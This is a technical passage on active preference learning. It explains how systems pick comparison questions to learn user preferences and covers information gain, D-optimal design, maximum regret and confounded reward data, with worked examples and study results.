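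If the system can also ask membership queries, the problem becomes manageable. For a net with r rules and e arrows among n attributes, their algorithm needs at most r + e + 1 equivalence queries and e × log₂ n membership queries, with the logarithm rounded up. Susan's net has six rules, two arrows and six attributes, so the limits are 9 equivalence queries and 6 membership queries. If her clothes had 1,000 attributes and she still cared about the same three, the membership limit would rise to 20 and the equivalence limit would stay at 9. Doubling the number of attributes raises the membership limit by only one query per arrow.

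The logarithm comes from a bisection over attributes. The algorithm starts with two backgrounds in which the same contrast gets different answers. It then switches half of the attributes in one background to their levels in the other and repeats the question. The table shows this for the user who checks sources only in long summaries.

| Length | Wording | Chart | Layout | Does the user prefer sources? |
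|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Plain | No | Paragraphs | No |
| Long | Technical | Yes | Bullet points | Yes |
| Long | Technical | No | Paragraphs | Yes |
| Long | Plain | No | Paragraphs | Yes |

The third row differs from the first only in length and wording, so at least one of these must matter. The fourth row differs from the first only in length, so length is a parent, and two questions were enough to identify it among four candidates.

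Koriche and Zanuttini also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. But the saving depends on having few arrows, because a preference with k parents has 2ᵏ rules. If the preference for sources depended on all four other attributes, the assistant would again have to learn 16 rules.

A simpler test works for nets in which no attribute has more than one parent. The system asks about the target in two opposite backgrounds, with every other attribute at one level in the first and at the other level in the second. If the target has a parent, the parent's level changes between the backgrounds, so the answers will differ. Asking in both directions takes four membership queries per attribute, and a bisection then finds the parent. The test can fail when the target has two parents. Susan, for example, prefers a red shirt with an all-black outfit and also with an all-white one,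 so the opposite backgrounds give the same answer.

All these results assume that people answer without error. The user in the table picks the summary with sources 78% of the time when it is long and 50% of the time when it is short. The assistant would need about 30 answers to tell these rates apart reliably, so each step of the bisection would take about 30 questions. The results also exclude nets with cycles. If Susan wanted her jacket and trousers to be different colours, her preference for each would depend on the other, and the algorithm might not find the correct net.

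### Contextual feature queries

Many preferences change gradually with context. The hotter a stove is, the further a robot arm should stay from it, and when the stove is off, the distance may not matter. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) developed the contextual feature query, a type of question for learning such relationships. The person sees two states of the robot and its surroundings and says in which one the robot better respects "the feature of stove distance given its context", or that the two are equal.

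The two states do not have to match in their other attributes. A person might compare an arm close to a cold stove with an arm further away from a hot one, while the arm's height and the object it holds also differ. The instruction to judge only stove distance does the isolating, so the method relies on people being able to ignore everything else. It works as follows:

1. The system collects answers about one attribute, such as distance from the stove.
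2. It trains a small neural network to turn the distance and the rest of the state into a score between 0 and 1, so that states in which people think the robot respects the distance better get higher scores. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues call this score a calibrated feature. When the stove is off, every distance should get about the same score.
3. It repeats this for each attribute whose importance depends on the context.
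4. It asks ordinary preference questions to learn a weight for each score, and adds up the weighted scores as in the usual utility formula.

The last step keeps the additive model but moves the interactions into the scores. If the person later cares more about speed and less about safety, the system only has to learn new weights.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm carrying a block, a cup or a utensil, with three attributes in each task. They compared it with systems that learned from ordinary preference questions across one or more training tasks. Every system first received 100 questions if one attribute depended on context, or 300 if all three did. It then had to learn ten new sets of weights from a few preference questions. The table shows how often the resulting models correctly predicted the simulated person's choice after five of these questions,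 as a range across the tasks and attributes tested.

| Attributes that depend on context | Calibrated features | Best comparison system |
|---|---|---|
| One | 75–86% | 65–74% |
| All three | 79–81% | 71–75% |

The advantage was between 6 and 15 percentage points when one attribute depended on context, and between 4 and 9 when all three did. In the easier one-attribute case, the researchers told their system which attribute it was, so it could spend all 100 early questions on that attribute. The simulated people also gave the right answer more than 99% of the time when two states differed by a quarter of the scale.

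The learned scores often failed to reflect that distance stops mattering when the stove is off or the cup is empty. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues attribute this to choosing pairs of states at random, which can miss important parts of the range.

They also ran a study with 12 people, who each answered 100 questions about a utensil's distance from a person and 100 about the robot hand's distance from a stove. For each attribute, participants then rated how well each of four unlabelled models captured their preference, on a scale from 4 to 28.

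| Answers used to train the model | 0 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 12.3 | 19.4 | 22.3 | 22.7 |

Most of the improvement came from the first 50 answers. People rated how satisfied they were with a picture of the model, not whether the model predicted their choices, and the instructions had told them which part of the context to think about. Still, the study suggests that people can answer this kind of question.

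The dependences also varied from person to person. Seven of the 12 participants gave roughly the same description of how stove heat should affect distance, but the other five each described something different, so a designer who assumed the most common pattern would have been wrong about those five. One of them wanted the hand to stay further from a hotter stove except when it was holding a spatula, and another wanted it to stay outside a fixed circle around the stove.

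### Kagan's objection to contrast arguments

Moral philosophers also compare cases that differ in one respect, and they disagree about how far the results generalise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a pair that James Rachels published in 1975. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water, and lets him die. Rachels argues that Smith's behaviour is no worse than Jones's, and concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

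In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) objects to generalizing from this pair of cases to killing in general. The generalization assumes that a factor that matters morally must make a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. Kagan thinks this in turn assumes that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from each factor, and he gives two reasons for doubting that it is.

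If one matched pair of cases can prove that killing is no worse than letting die, another pair in which killing seems far worse can prove the opposite. Nobody has explained, either, why the factors in a case should be added rather than, for example, multiplied. If they are multiplied, a factor that matters a great deal in one case makes no difference in a case where another factor is zero. Frances Kamm defends a similar view, the Principle of Contextual Interaction, which holds that a property can have different effects in different contexts.

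Scott Hill has since proposed a case of the kind Kagan had in mind. A man finds his cousin drowning and chooses to kill him, although he could just let him die. Hill judges this worse than what Jones did. He also argues that Rachels did not match his cases properly, because Jones could choose between killing and letting die, while Smith could not merely let his cousin die.

Hill concludes in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology* that people's intuitions about at least one of these sets of cases must be mistaken. A philosopher who accepts Kagan's objection can instead hold that both sets of intuitions are right, and that the difference between killing and letting die matters against one background but not the other. Warren Quinn's account suggests how this could happen. According to Quinn, killing is harder to justify than letting die, but the two can be equally bad when unjustified.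 Neither Smith nor Jones has any justification, so the difference would not show up in Rachels's pair.

The most careful reply to Kagan defends addition itself. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, argues that the problem lies in a careless definition of it, according to which the value of "X and Y" is the value of X plus the value of Y:

v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(Y)

If this definition were correct, happiness would add the same value to the life of a good person as to the life of a bad one. That would rule out Kant's view that it is better for a virtuous person to be happy and for a vicious person to be unhappy. The definition also has the absurd consequence that every statement has zero value, because when Y is the same statement as X, the formula gives v(X) = 2v(X).

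Brown traces the error to double counting. "She is virtuous" and "she is happy" both imply "she is virtuous or happy", so the sum counts this shared part twice. His corrected formula adds only the part of Y that does not overlap with X:

v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(not X, or Y)

This version is compatible with Kant's view, because happiness adds a different part to a virtuous life than to a vicious one. Brown thinks "Naive Additive Fallacy" would be a better name for Kagan's fallacy.

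The reply defends additivity but does not establish Rachels's conclusion. The corrected formula can express almost any ranking of complete cases as a sum, even one in which a factor matters in one case and not in another. A philosopher who wants to generalise from a single pair therefore still needs a separate reason to believe that the factors do not interact.

### Choosing which backgrounds to test

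A designer can rarely test every background, but some are much more useful than others. A good rule is to begin with the background in which the system will use the answer, and then test the ones most likely to change it:

1. Ask about the target in the most common background. If the assistant mostly writes long, technical summaries, it should ask about sources in those.
2. Switch all the other attributes at once and ask again. If the answer changes, use bisection to find an attribute responsible.
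3. If the answer stays the same, return to the common background and switch the other attributes one at a time, starting with those most likely to matter. This would reveal the dependence in Susan's choice of shirt.
4. When an attribute has more than two levels, include any level at which the target might stop mattering, such as a stove that is off.
5. Stop when no remaining background could change what the system does.

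With five two-level attributes, this takes at most six contrasts instead of 16, although it can miss a preference that appears only in one of the untested combinations. At 30 answers per contrast, six contrasts still require 180 questions. An assistant that can ask only ten questions should ask them all in the most common background and apply the result only to summaries with that background.

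## Scoring candidate questions by what the answer would teach

Once the designer has chosen a form of question and a background, many comparisons are still possible. A question about trading reading time for more sources could involve four extra minutes or eight, and a robot arm can carry a cup along any of thousands of paths. The system scores each candidate by how much the answer would probably teach it, then asks the highest-scoring one. It usually plans only one question ahead, because finding the best complete sequence takes too much computing time.

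### Volume removal

The 2017 driving system of Sadigh and colleagues used a score called volume removal, where volume is the total probability of all possible users before rescaling. In the update by hand, the four prior probabilities added up to 1. After the user picked the summary with sources, the four products added up to 0.670, so that answer removed a volume of 0.330. The opposite answer would have removed 0.670.

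The score is the average of these two amounts, weighted by how likely each answer is. If the system expects the user to pick A with probability p, then

expected volume removed = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p) = 0.5 − 2(p − 0.5)²

For the sources contrast, p is 0.670 and the score is 0.442. The squared term is never negative, so the maximum score is 0.5, reached exactly when p is 0.5.

Suppose the assistant shows the user the same summary twice. Every possible user picks each copy with probability 0.5, so p is 0.5 and the question gets the highest possible score. But the assistant learns nothing from the answer, because Bayes' rule halves the probability of every possible user and rescaling then doubles it back to its original value.

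In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved this result for any number of options. They concluded that volume removal had worked in earlier robots only because the search for the best question tended to stop at some other pair before reaching an identical one. Almost identical pairs are also a problem. A robot learning what speed a person prefers, between 0 and 10 metres per second, would ask them to compare 4.9 with 5.1. A correct answer would halve the range, but hardly anyone could see the difference.

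Closely related scores are still in use. For example, the system in *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (2024) picks the question whose two answers are closest to equally likely.

### Information gain

Information gain corrects the fault by subtracting the person's own uncertainty from the system's:

information gain = H(system's prediction) − average of H(each possible user's choice)

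H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For an answer with probability p, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). A choice with two equally likely answers has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain one has 0. The difference between the two terms equals the expected drop in the system's uncertainty about the weights. A good question therefore has an answer that the system cannot predict but the person can give with confidence.

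The smallest example has one attribute and a weight that is equally likely to be −1 or +1. Before the answer, the system always gives each option a probability of one half, so its uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit whatever the options are.

| Attribute difference | Chance that the user picks their preferred option | User's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0 |
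| 1 | 0.731 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Volume removal gives all four questions the same score of 0.5. Under information gain, the identical options come last.

With several weights, the system draws a sample of M weight lists from the posterior and uses

information gain ≈ (1/M) × Σ P(q | w) × log₂( M × P(q | w) / Σ P(q | w′) )

The first sum covers every answer q and every sampled weight list w. The second covers all the sampled lists w′ for the same answer. In the example with a difference of 1, the sample contains only −1 and +1. For the answer "A", the two terms are 0.731 × log₂(1.462) = 0.401 and 0.269 × log₂(0.538) = −0.241, which add up to 0.160. The answer "B" also gives 0.160, so the total is 0.320, and half of that is 0.16 bits.

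The whole procedure, as Bıyık and colleagues ran it in simulation, works like this:

1. The computer generates a pool of 500,000 random pairs of robot movements and records the difference vector of each.
2. It draws 100 weight lists from the current posterior.
3. For each pair, it calculates the probability of each answer under each of the 100 lists.
4. It puts these probabilities into the formula and shows the person the pair with the highest score.
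5. It updates the posterior with the answer and returns to step 2.

Choosing one question by information gain requires computing 100 million probabilities, one for each combination of 500,000 pairs, 100 lists and two answers. Volume removal requires the same probabilities, so information gain takes about as much computation.

The next table applies both scores to the four possible users from the update worked by hand. Each user has a weight of 0 or −0.25 per minute and a weight of 0.25 or 1.25 for sources.

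| Question | Expected volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical summaries | 0.500 | 0 |
| Sources or no sources | 0.442 | 0.038 |
| Four minutes shorter or longer | 0.473 | 0.041 |
| Shorter with sources, or longer without | 0.370 | 0.059 |
| Longer with sources, or shorter without | 0.494 | 0.079 |

The confounded question in the fourth row scores higher than either one-attribute contrast because the score includes information about both weights. If the score included only information about the sources weight, the sources contrast would score 0.038 bits and the confounded question 0.029. The robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) concentrates on chosen weights by starting out uncertain about them and nearly sure of the rest.

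### Tests with simulated and real people

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two scores on four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, a car on a road with another vehicle, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a robot arm reaching past obstacles. They created 100 simulated users with random weights and measured how closely the direction of the estimated weights matched that of the true weights. Learning was faster with information gain in all four tasks, and the simulated users gave fewer wrong answers to its questions, especially early on.

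It also learned faster when users could answer "about equal". Allowing this answer helps volume removal because a pair of identical options no longer splits the answers evenly. In the researchers' model, a person who sees such a pair says "about equal" 46% of the time and picks each option 27% of the time.

Fifteen people then tried the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 tried a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced which question. After every question, they rated how easy the choice was on a seven-point scale. They rated the questions chosen by information gain significantly easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the two simulations, they also said significantly less often that they could not tell the options apart.

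At the end of the simulations, participants saw the best movement according to each set of learned weights. On average they preferred the one from information gain, again by a significant margin. This is good evidence against volume removal, but participants did not answer randomly chosen questions. In the simulations, random questions led to only slightly more wrong answers than information gain.

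### How the choice model affects the score

Information gain avoids hard questions only if the choice model predicts that people make more mistakes on them. In *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017) proved that when every question has the same error rate, information gain depends only on how evenly the system's probability is split over which option the person truly prefers. With a 10% error rate, any evenly split comparison yields 0.53 bits, even a hard one such as 4.9 against 5.1 metres per second.

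Under the same assumption, Pallone and colleagues also proved that choosing the best question one at a time is optimal over any number of questions, as long as the system can always build an evenly split one. Bıyık and colleagues have a weaker guarantee for the logistic model. Asking three times as many questions as the best possible sequence contains, each chosen without looking ahead, collects at least 95% of the information in that sequence.

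The logistic model has the opposite weakness. In the table for one weight, the score keeps rising as the options move further apart. This happens because the model predicts almost no mistakes on very different options, but people may find such options hard to compare.

### Info-Synth

Info-Synth, a method from May 2026, uses a choice model in which both extremes are unreliable. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) describe each user by an ideal point, the list of attribute levels that the user would like best. The user tends to pick the option closer to this point. If option A is at distance a from the ideal and option B is at distance b, then

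P(user picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)), where f = (b² − a²) / (σ₀ × √(a⁴ + b⁴))

The number σ₀ sets the amount of noise. The denominator grows when both options are far from the ideal, so the user's judgement of them becomes less reliable. For example, suppose a user's ideal summary takes 11 minutes to read and σ₀ is 0.5. The longer summary is closer to the ideal in every row.

| Reading times of the two summaries | Chance that the user picks the closer one |
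|---|---|
| 9.9 and 10.1 minutes | 63% |
| 9 and 11 minutes | 88% |
| 1 and 19 minutes | 65% |

The second part of the method replaces the search through a pool. Info-Synth calculates the best pair directly, on the assumption that the posterior is roughly bell-shaped:

1. It places the midpoint between the two options at the average of the posterior, so that both answers are equally likely.
2. It moves the options apart in the direction in which the user's ideal is most uncertain.
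3. It searches for the distance at which users would answer with the most confidence.

For the last step, Nadagouda and colleagues derive that each option should lie about √V from the midpoint, where V is the sum of the posterior variances of all the attributes. If the assistant estimates the ideal length at 10 minutes with a standard deviation of 2, it should offer 8 and 12 minutes. When the standard deviation has fallen to 1, it should offer 9 and 11.

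The first two steps resemble the polyhedral method and, like it, can fail to isolate one preference because the two options can differ in several attributes at once.

Often the calculated options do not exist, as when the assistant has to choose from summaries that someone has already written. Replacing each option with its nearest neighbour can make the pair less informative, because the two neighbours may differ in another direction or lie too close together. Info-Synth therefore evaluates each available pair as a whole. When there are few attributes, it estimates how much less information the pair would give than the ideal pair. This takes too long with many attributes, so it instead measures how far the pair's midpoint and difference vector are from the ideal ones. Either way, it then calculates the exact information gain only for the best pairs.

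In simulations with 100 questions per user, Info-Synth estimated the ideal point more accurately than random questions did. When σ₀ was 0.1, it was also more accurate than an earlier method for calculating questions, but the two were about equal when σ₀ was 0.001. The earlier method assumes a different choice model, so the comparison favours Info-Synth.

Nadagouda and colleagues also tested the version for existing options on choices three people had made between summaries of Reddit posts (1,874, 1,010 and 837 choices). Calculating the exact information gain for only 60% or 20% of the pairs took much less time than calculating it for all of them and gave about the same accuracy, though the 20% version needed somewhat more questions. In a third test, the method tuned three settings of a simulated wheeled robot and did at least as well as a search through a pool.

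All these answers came from simulations or old records. The tests show that the calculation is fast and accurate, but not that people become less reliable when options are very different.

### Fisher information

Statisticians have an older measure, Fisher information, which shows how precisely answers can determine a weight near its current estimate. For a one-attribute contrast with difference d, each answer contributes

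d² × p × (1 − p)

where p is the probability that the user picks A. After n answers, the standard error of the weight is about 1 divided by the square root of n times this amount. For the running user, the sources contrast gives 0.777 × 0.223 = 0.173 per answer, so 100 answers give a standard error of 0.24.

A larger difference increases d² but makes the choice more predictable, which reduces p(1 − p). For this user's weight of −0.25 per minute, the formula gives 3.1 per answer for a four-minute difference, 7.0 for 9.6 minutes, and only 2.7 for 20 minutes. The best difference is the one at which the user picks the shorter summary about 92% of the time.

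In the example where the weight was either −1 or +1, larger differences were always better because only the sign was unknown. The size of a weight, however, can be learned only from the user's mistakes.

### D-optimal design

With several weights, Fisher information becomes a matrix. For each question, the system computes p(1 − p)xxᵀ, where x is the question's difference vector, and adds up the results. The inverse of this sum approximates the remaining uncertainty in the weights. A D-optimal design is the set of questions that maximizes the determinant of the sum, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible.

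The determinant detects confounding. The table shows it for two answers from the running user, with wording held constant.

| First question | Second question | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter with sources, or longer without | The same again | 0 |
| Shorter with sources, or longer without | Sources or no sources | 0.24 |
| Four minutes shorter or longer | Sources or no sources | 0.54 |
| Shorter with sources, or longer without | Longer with sources, or shorter without | 1.36 |

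Repeating the confounded question leaves the determinant at zero. In the best pair, each question varies both attributes. One measures the value of sources plus four minutes and the other measures the value of sources minus four minutes, so the two answers separate the weights only when combined. Choosing questions by D-optimality therefore keeps the attributes from being confounded across the set, but it does not make each question isolate a preference.

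Other designs summarise the matrix differently. An A-optimal design minimises the sum of the variances of the weights. According to *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026), an E-optimal design improves the estimate of the combination of weights that the answers reveal least about. The paper also notes that Fisher information depends on the unknown weights, through p. The system therefore has to use its current estimate of the weights, and if that estimate is badly wrong, the ranking of the questions will be too.

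Fisher information and information gain are closely related. When the posterior is Gaussian, its entropy depends on the determinant of its covariance matrix. Reducing uncertainty then amounts to D-optimal design, provided that the total Fisher information includes earlier answers.

### Choosing comparisons for language models

D-optimal design doesn't require sampling from a posterior, so it is practical for models with thousands of features. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) used it in *Reviving The Classics* to choose training data for reward models. They calculated Fisher information for the last layer alone because that layer, like the utility formula, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.

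One study compared eight selection rules on three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and two datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. In each round, a rule selected 125 to 1,000 comparisons from a pool of about 20,000. The two D-optimal rules, one of which took earlier answers into account, ranked new responses most accurately and gave the most stable results. They did better than choosing the closest calls or the pairs with the largest predicted difference.

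Existing reward models supplied the answers in place of people. The features also have no names, so a designer may learn the model's internal weights from a well-chosen comparison without learning whether people care about length or tone. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that these methods approximate a complicated reward model with a simple one near the current estimate, and that researchers have not fully studied how good the approximation is.

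The purpose of estimating weights precisely is to train a better language model, so Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, give more importance to the errors in the weights that would most affect the trained model's responses. Their method chooses all the comparisons before anyone answers any. In a simulation with 12 features, the gap between the resulting model and the best possible one was 4–44% smaller than with Dope, an earlier optimal-design method.

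They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on half of a pool of 160,800 human comparisons. GPT-4.1, acting as judge, preferred the model's responses more often when their method had chosen the half than when it was chosen arbitrarily, which is a weak baseline.

### Maximum regret

Some uncertainty about the weights does not affect what the system will do. Suppose the assistant can write only two kinds of summary, a six-minute one without sources and a ten-minute one with sources. The right choice depends on whether sources are worth more than four extra minutes to the user. If they are, the assistant should include them whether they are worth five minutes or fifty.

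*Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) builds a score on this idea for robots that plan paths. Each possible list of weights has a best path. If P is the best path for one list, its regret under another list is P's cost under the other list divided by the cost of that list's best path. A ratio of 1 means that P is just as good as that best path, and a ratio of 2 means that P's cost is twice as high as necessary.

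The method works in four steps:

1. The computer samples possible weight lists and finds the best path for each.
2. For every pair of lists, it calculates the regret of each path under the other list's weights and adds the two.
3. It multiplies the sum by the posterior probabilities of both lists, so that unlikely users count for little.
4. It shows the two paths with the highest result and updates the posterior with the person's answer.

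Two very different weight lists that lead to the same path have the lowest possible regret, so the system does not ask a question to tell them apart. In the summary example, three of the four possible users from the update by hand would choose the ten-minute summary with sources. Only the user who cares about time and just slightly about sources would choose the short one. The assistant has to find out whether it is helping that user, but it can ignore the differences among the other three.

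Wilde and colleagues compared this regret score with information gain over ten questions, repeating each experiment 200 times with simulated users. In a driving task with four attributes, information gain estimated the weights more accurately, but both methods produced equally good final paths. In a version with more attributes, the typical path learned with the regret score was close to the best one after eight questions, while the typical path learned with information gain still had an error of about 5% after ten.

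The gap was widest for a mobile robot with 19 weights. The regret method found the best path in nearly all trials after five questions, although the two methods estimated the weights equally badly. The robot had at most 32 paths to choose from, which makes this a favourable case for regret.

Choosing questions by regret also made them easier to answer, because the two paths in each question differ a lot in cost for at least one plausible user. In the simpler driving task, the users, who were all simulated, answered correctly 94% of the time with regret and 84% with information gain.

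*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) applies the same principle but lets the designer specify which differences between weights matter, such as differences in how they rank the robot's behaviours. This method outperformed information gain in a simulated task, an assistive robot task and a language task.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) covers the case where the system only needs to predict which option a person prefers. Suppose the system uses one-attribute contrasts to find the signs of ten weights, nine equal to 1 and one equal to 0.1. A rule that reduces uncertainty about all the weights equally needs on the order of 10 / 0.1² = 1,000 answers. The paper's rule stops asking about a weight once its sign is clear, so it needs on the order of 10 + 1 / 0.1² = 110 answers.

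### Which score to use

Information gain is a sensible default when one person answers a few questions and the designer wants to learn the weights themselves. It works with a rough prior and takes no more computation than the older score, volume removal, so there is little reason to use the latter. The designer should cap the differences between options if very dissimilar ones would confuse people. Info-Synth makes more sense when the system can create options freely and the user has a favorite level of each attribute, such as a preferred room temperature.

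D-optimal design suits large batches of questions that many people will answer before the next update, especially when there is a reasonable first estimate of the weights. With one user and no earlier answers, that estimate is little better than a guess.

Maximum regret is best when the system has a known set of actions and only has to pick a good one. It is a poor choice for a designer who wants to report the preference or use it in other tasks, because a weight that makes no difference now may matter later. In Wilde and colleagues' experiment with the mobile robot, the quality of a learned path on one journey did not predict how well the same weights worked on another.

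All of these scores can rank a question whose options differ in several attributes above one whose options differ in only one. A designer who wants each answer to reveal one preference should therefore remove unsuitable questions from the pool first, then use the score to choose among the rest.

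## Finding the unsettled preference and directing questions at it

Before directing questions at one weight, a designer has to find out which weights are still unsettled. Most systems already have some data about the person, such as earlier choices or demonstrations in which the person guided a robot through the task. These data usually settle some weights and leave others uncertain.

### When earlier data leave a weight open

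Suppose the summary assistant's data are confounded because the shorter summary was the one with sources in all 200 recorded choices. The assistant can still predict the user's next choice if it follows the same pattern, so accurate predictions do not show that it has the right weights.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed how badly this can go. They took three simulated robot tasks, each with a formula for scoring the robot's performance, and used the formula to answer 52,326 comparisons per task. They trained a neural network on the answers to score the robot's behaviour, then trained a robot by trial and error to maximise the network's score. For comparison, they trained a second robot directly on the formula.

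| Task | New comparisons the network got right | Success rate, robot trained on the network | Success rate, robot trained on the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, a robot arm brings a spoon to a person's mouth. Nearly all the training movements approached from the front, so the spoon got closer to the mouth as it moved from front to back. The network rewarded how far back the spoon was instead of how close it was to the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the mouth and then behind the person's head. The network scored this higher than correct feeding (277 against 124). The test comparisons contained the same kind of movements as the training data, so they did not reveal the error. Comparing a spoon 5 centimetres in front of the mouth with one 20 centimetres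 behind it would have exposed it.

The reaching robot spun its arm instead of touching the target because fast arm movements were weakly correlated with high rewards in the training data. It improved greatly when Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant attributes such as joint speeds. The feeding robot did not, because the spoon's position matters and the network had learned the wrong relationship.

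Data for language models have the same problem. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, used a public dataset that scores answers for truthfulness and instruction-following. They simulated a person who weights truthfulness at 1/4 and instruction-following at 3/4. They then varied how strongly the two attributes correlated in the training data and measured how often the trained model predicted new choices correctly.

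| Correlation in the training data | Accuracy when new pairs have the same correlation | Accuracy when new pairs have a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy hardly changes on familiar pairs but falls by almost seven points on the others. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the third row is close to what a developer would get in practice. Separating strongly correlated attributes takes a lot of data.

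A person's purpose can also be confounded with the kind of prompt they write. In one widely used dataset, people judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and the two groups have different kinds of prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained models on data in which purpose and prompt always matched. When the two did not match, the models predicted fewer than 55% of choices correctly, which is little better than guessing.

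Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend that researchers vary attributes deliberately instead of collecting whatever users produce. The theoretical analysis in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), for example, assumes training pairs that differ in only one causal attribute.

### Choosing examples that separate two attributes

Active learning can sometimes find examples that separate confounded attributes without anyone naming those attributes. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, describe a classifier that has seen only red squares and blue circles, so it could be sorting by shape or by colour. Both rules give another red square the same label, so labelling one would not help the classifier choose between them. The rules disagree about a blue square, which makes the classifier's prediction for it uncertain.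 Uncertainty sampling, a standard method, asks about the examples with the least certain predictions, so it picks the blue square.

Tamkin and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds that other researchers had pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The task was to tell landbirds from waterbirds, but 95% of the birds in the training set had a matching background. Uncertainty sampling picked mismatched birds far more often than random sampling did. Its accuracy was 11 percentage points higher overall and 25 points higher on mismatched birds. Uncertainty sampling needed a fifth as many labels to match random sampling's final accuracy.

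These gains depended on pretraining the networks on a large collection of other images. Without pretraining, uncertainty sampling did no better than random sampling and sometimes did worse. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network already represents the bird and the background separately, so it can recognise examples in which the two don't match. The method gained only 1, 2 and 9 points on three other datasets, and nothing on tumour images or satellite photographs, which look very different from the pretraining images.

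The bird labels were also reliable, unlike many preferences. Uncertainty sampling has the same weakness as volume removal in that it cannot distinguish an informative example from one that the person would find hard to answer. It also needs a few mismatched examples in the pool. If every bird had a matching background, the system would have to create new pictures.

Results for preferences are less encouraging. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid-world tasks with misleading attributes. In one, an agent has to reach a goal while carrying a glass of water, which stops rippling when the agent stands still. The agent in the data usually stops at the goal, so the system can learn to reward still water instead of reaching the goal. Choosing comparisons by information gain or volume removal often gave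 no clear improvement over ordinary preference learning. Their method, which uses information gain to build a ranked list of behaviours, had the highest average reward in five of the six tasks, but they ran each task only five times and call the statistical evidence "not particularly strong".

Collecting more comparisons may not help either. After each round of training, Tien and colleagues added comparisons that included the robot's new behaviour to the data and trained again. After 50 rounds, the network was accurate on test comparisons, but the robot still performed badly.

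Another way to separate confounded attributes is to ask people for their reasons. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot has to pick up the larger of two cubes, and the larger cube is always red in the training data. A standard model predicted 98% of similar choices correctly, but only 54% after the researchers swapped the colours. They then added a second task in which the larger cube was blue, and attached the reason "the cube is larger" to every answer. Their method splits the numbers that represent a behaviour into a part that matches the reason and a remainder, and trains the model to predict the choice from the matching part. Accuracy after the colour swap rose to 82%, compared with 60% for a model trained on both tasks without reasons.

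Accuracy was still 78% when only a quarter of the answers came with reasons. A computer generated these reasons, and they were always correct. Real people may give a reason that did not affect their choice, so a designer could treat a stated reason as a hint about which attribute to test next.

### Detecting what demonstrations failed to teach

Demonstrations create a different problem. Suppose a person guides a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee across a table, concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The arm sometimes passes close to a laptop and sometimes far from it. The person may not care about the laptop, or may care but have been too busy with the cup to avoid it.

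*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each attribute a weight and an attention level, and assumes that their product determines how the attribute affects the demonstrations. A weight of 0.8 with no attention and a weight of 0 with full attention both give a product of zero, so the two cases look identical in the data. Standard methods assume equal attention to every attribute, so they estimate a weight close to zero in both cases.

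The researchers' method looks for attributes that vary a lot between demonstrations:

1. A language model removes attributes that a typical person would not consider necessary for the task, such as the distance to an apple.
2. For each remaining attribute, the system calculates the variance across the demonstrations.
3. It compares this variance with two reference distributions from simulated demonstrations, one for demonstrators who pursue the attribute and one for demonstrators who ignore it.
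4. It calculates the probability of every possible set of poorly taught attributes and picks the most probable set.
5. The robot names these attributes and asks for new demonstrations that concentrate on them.

The reference distributions are necessary because a variance that is large for one attribute may be normal for another. Suppose the variance in laptop distance across ten demonstrations is typically 1 when people attend to the laptop and 4 when they do not. If both cases are equally likely beforehand and the variances follow the chi-squared distribution that Merker and colleagues use, the probability that the person ignored the laptop is 5% for an observed variance of 1, 63% for a variance of 2, and 98% for a variance of 3.

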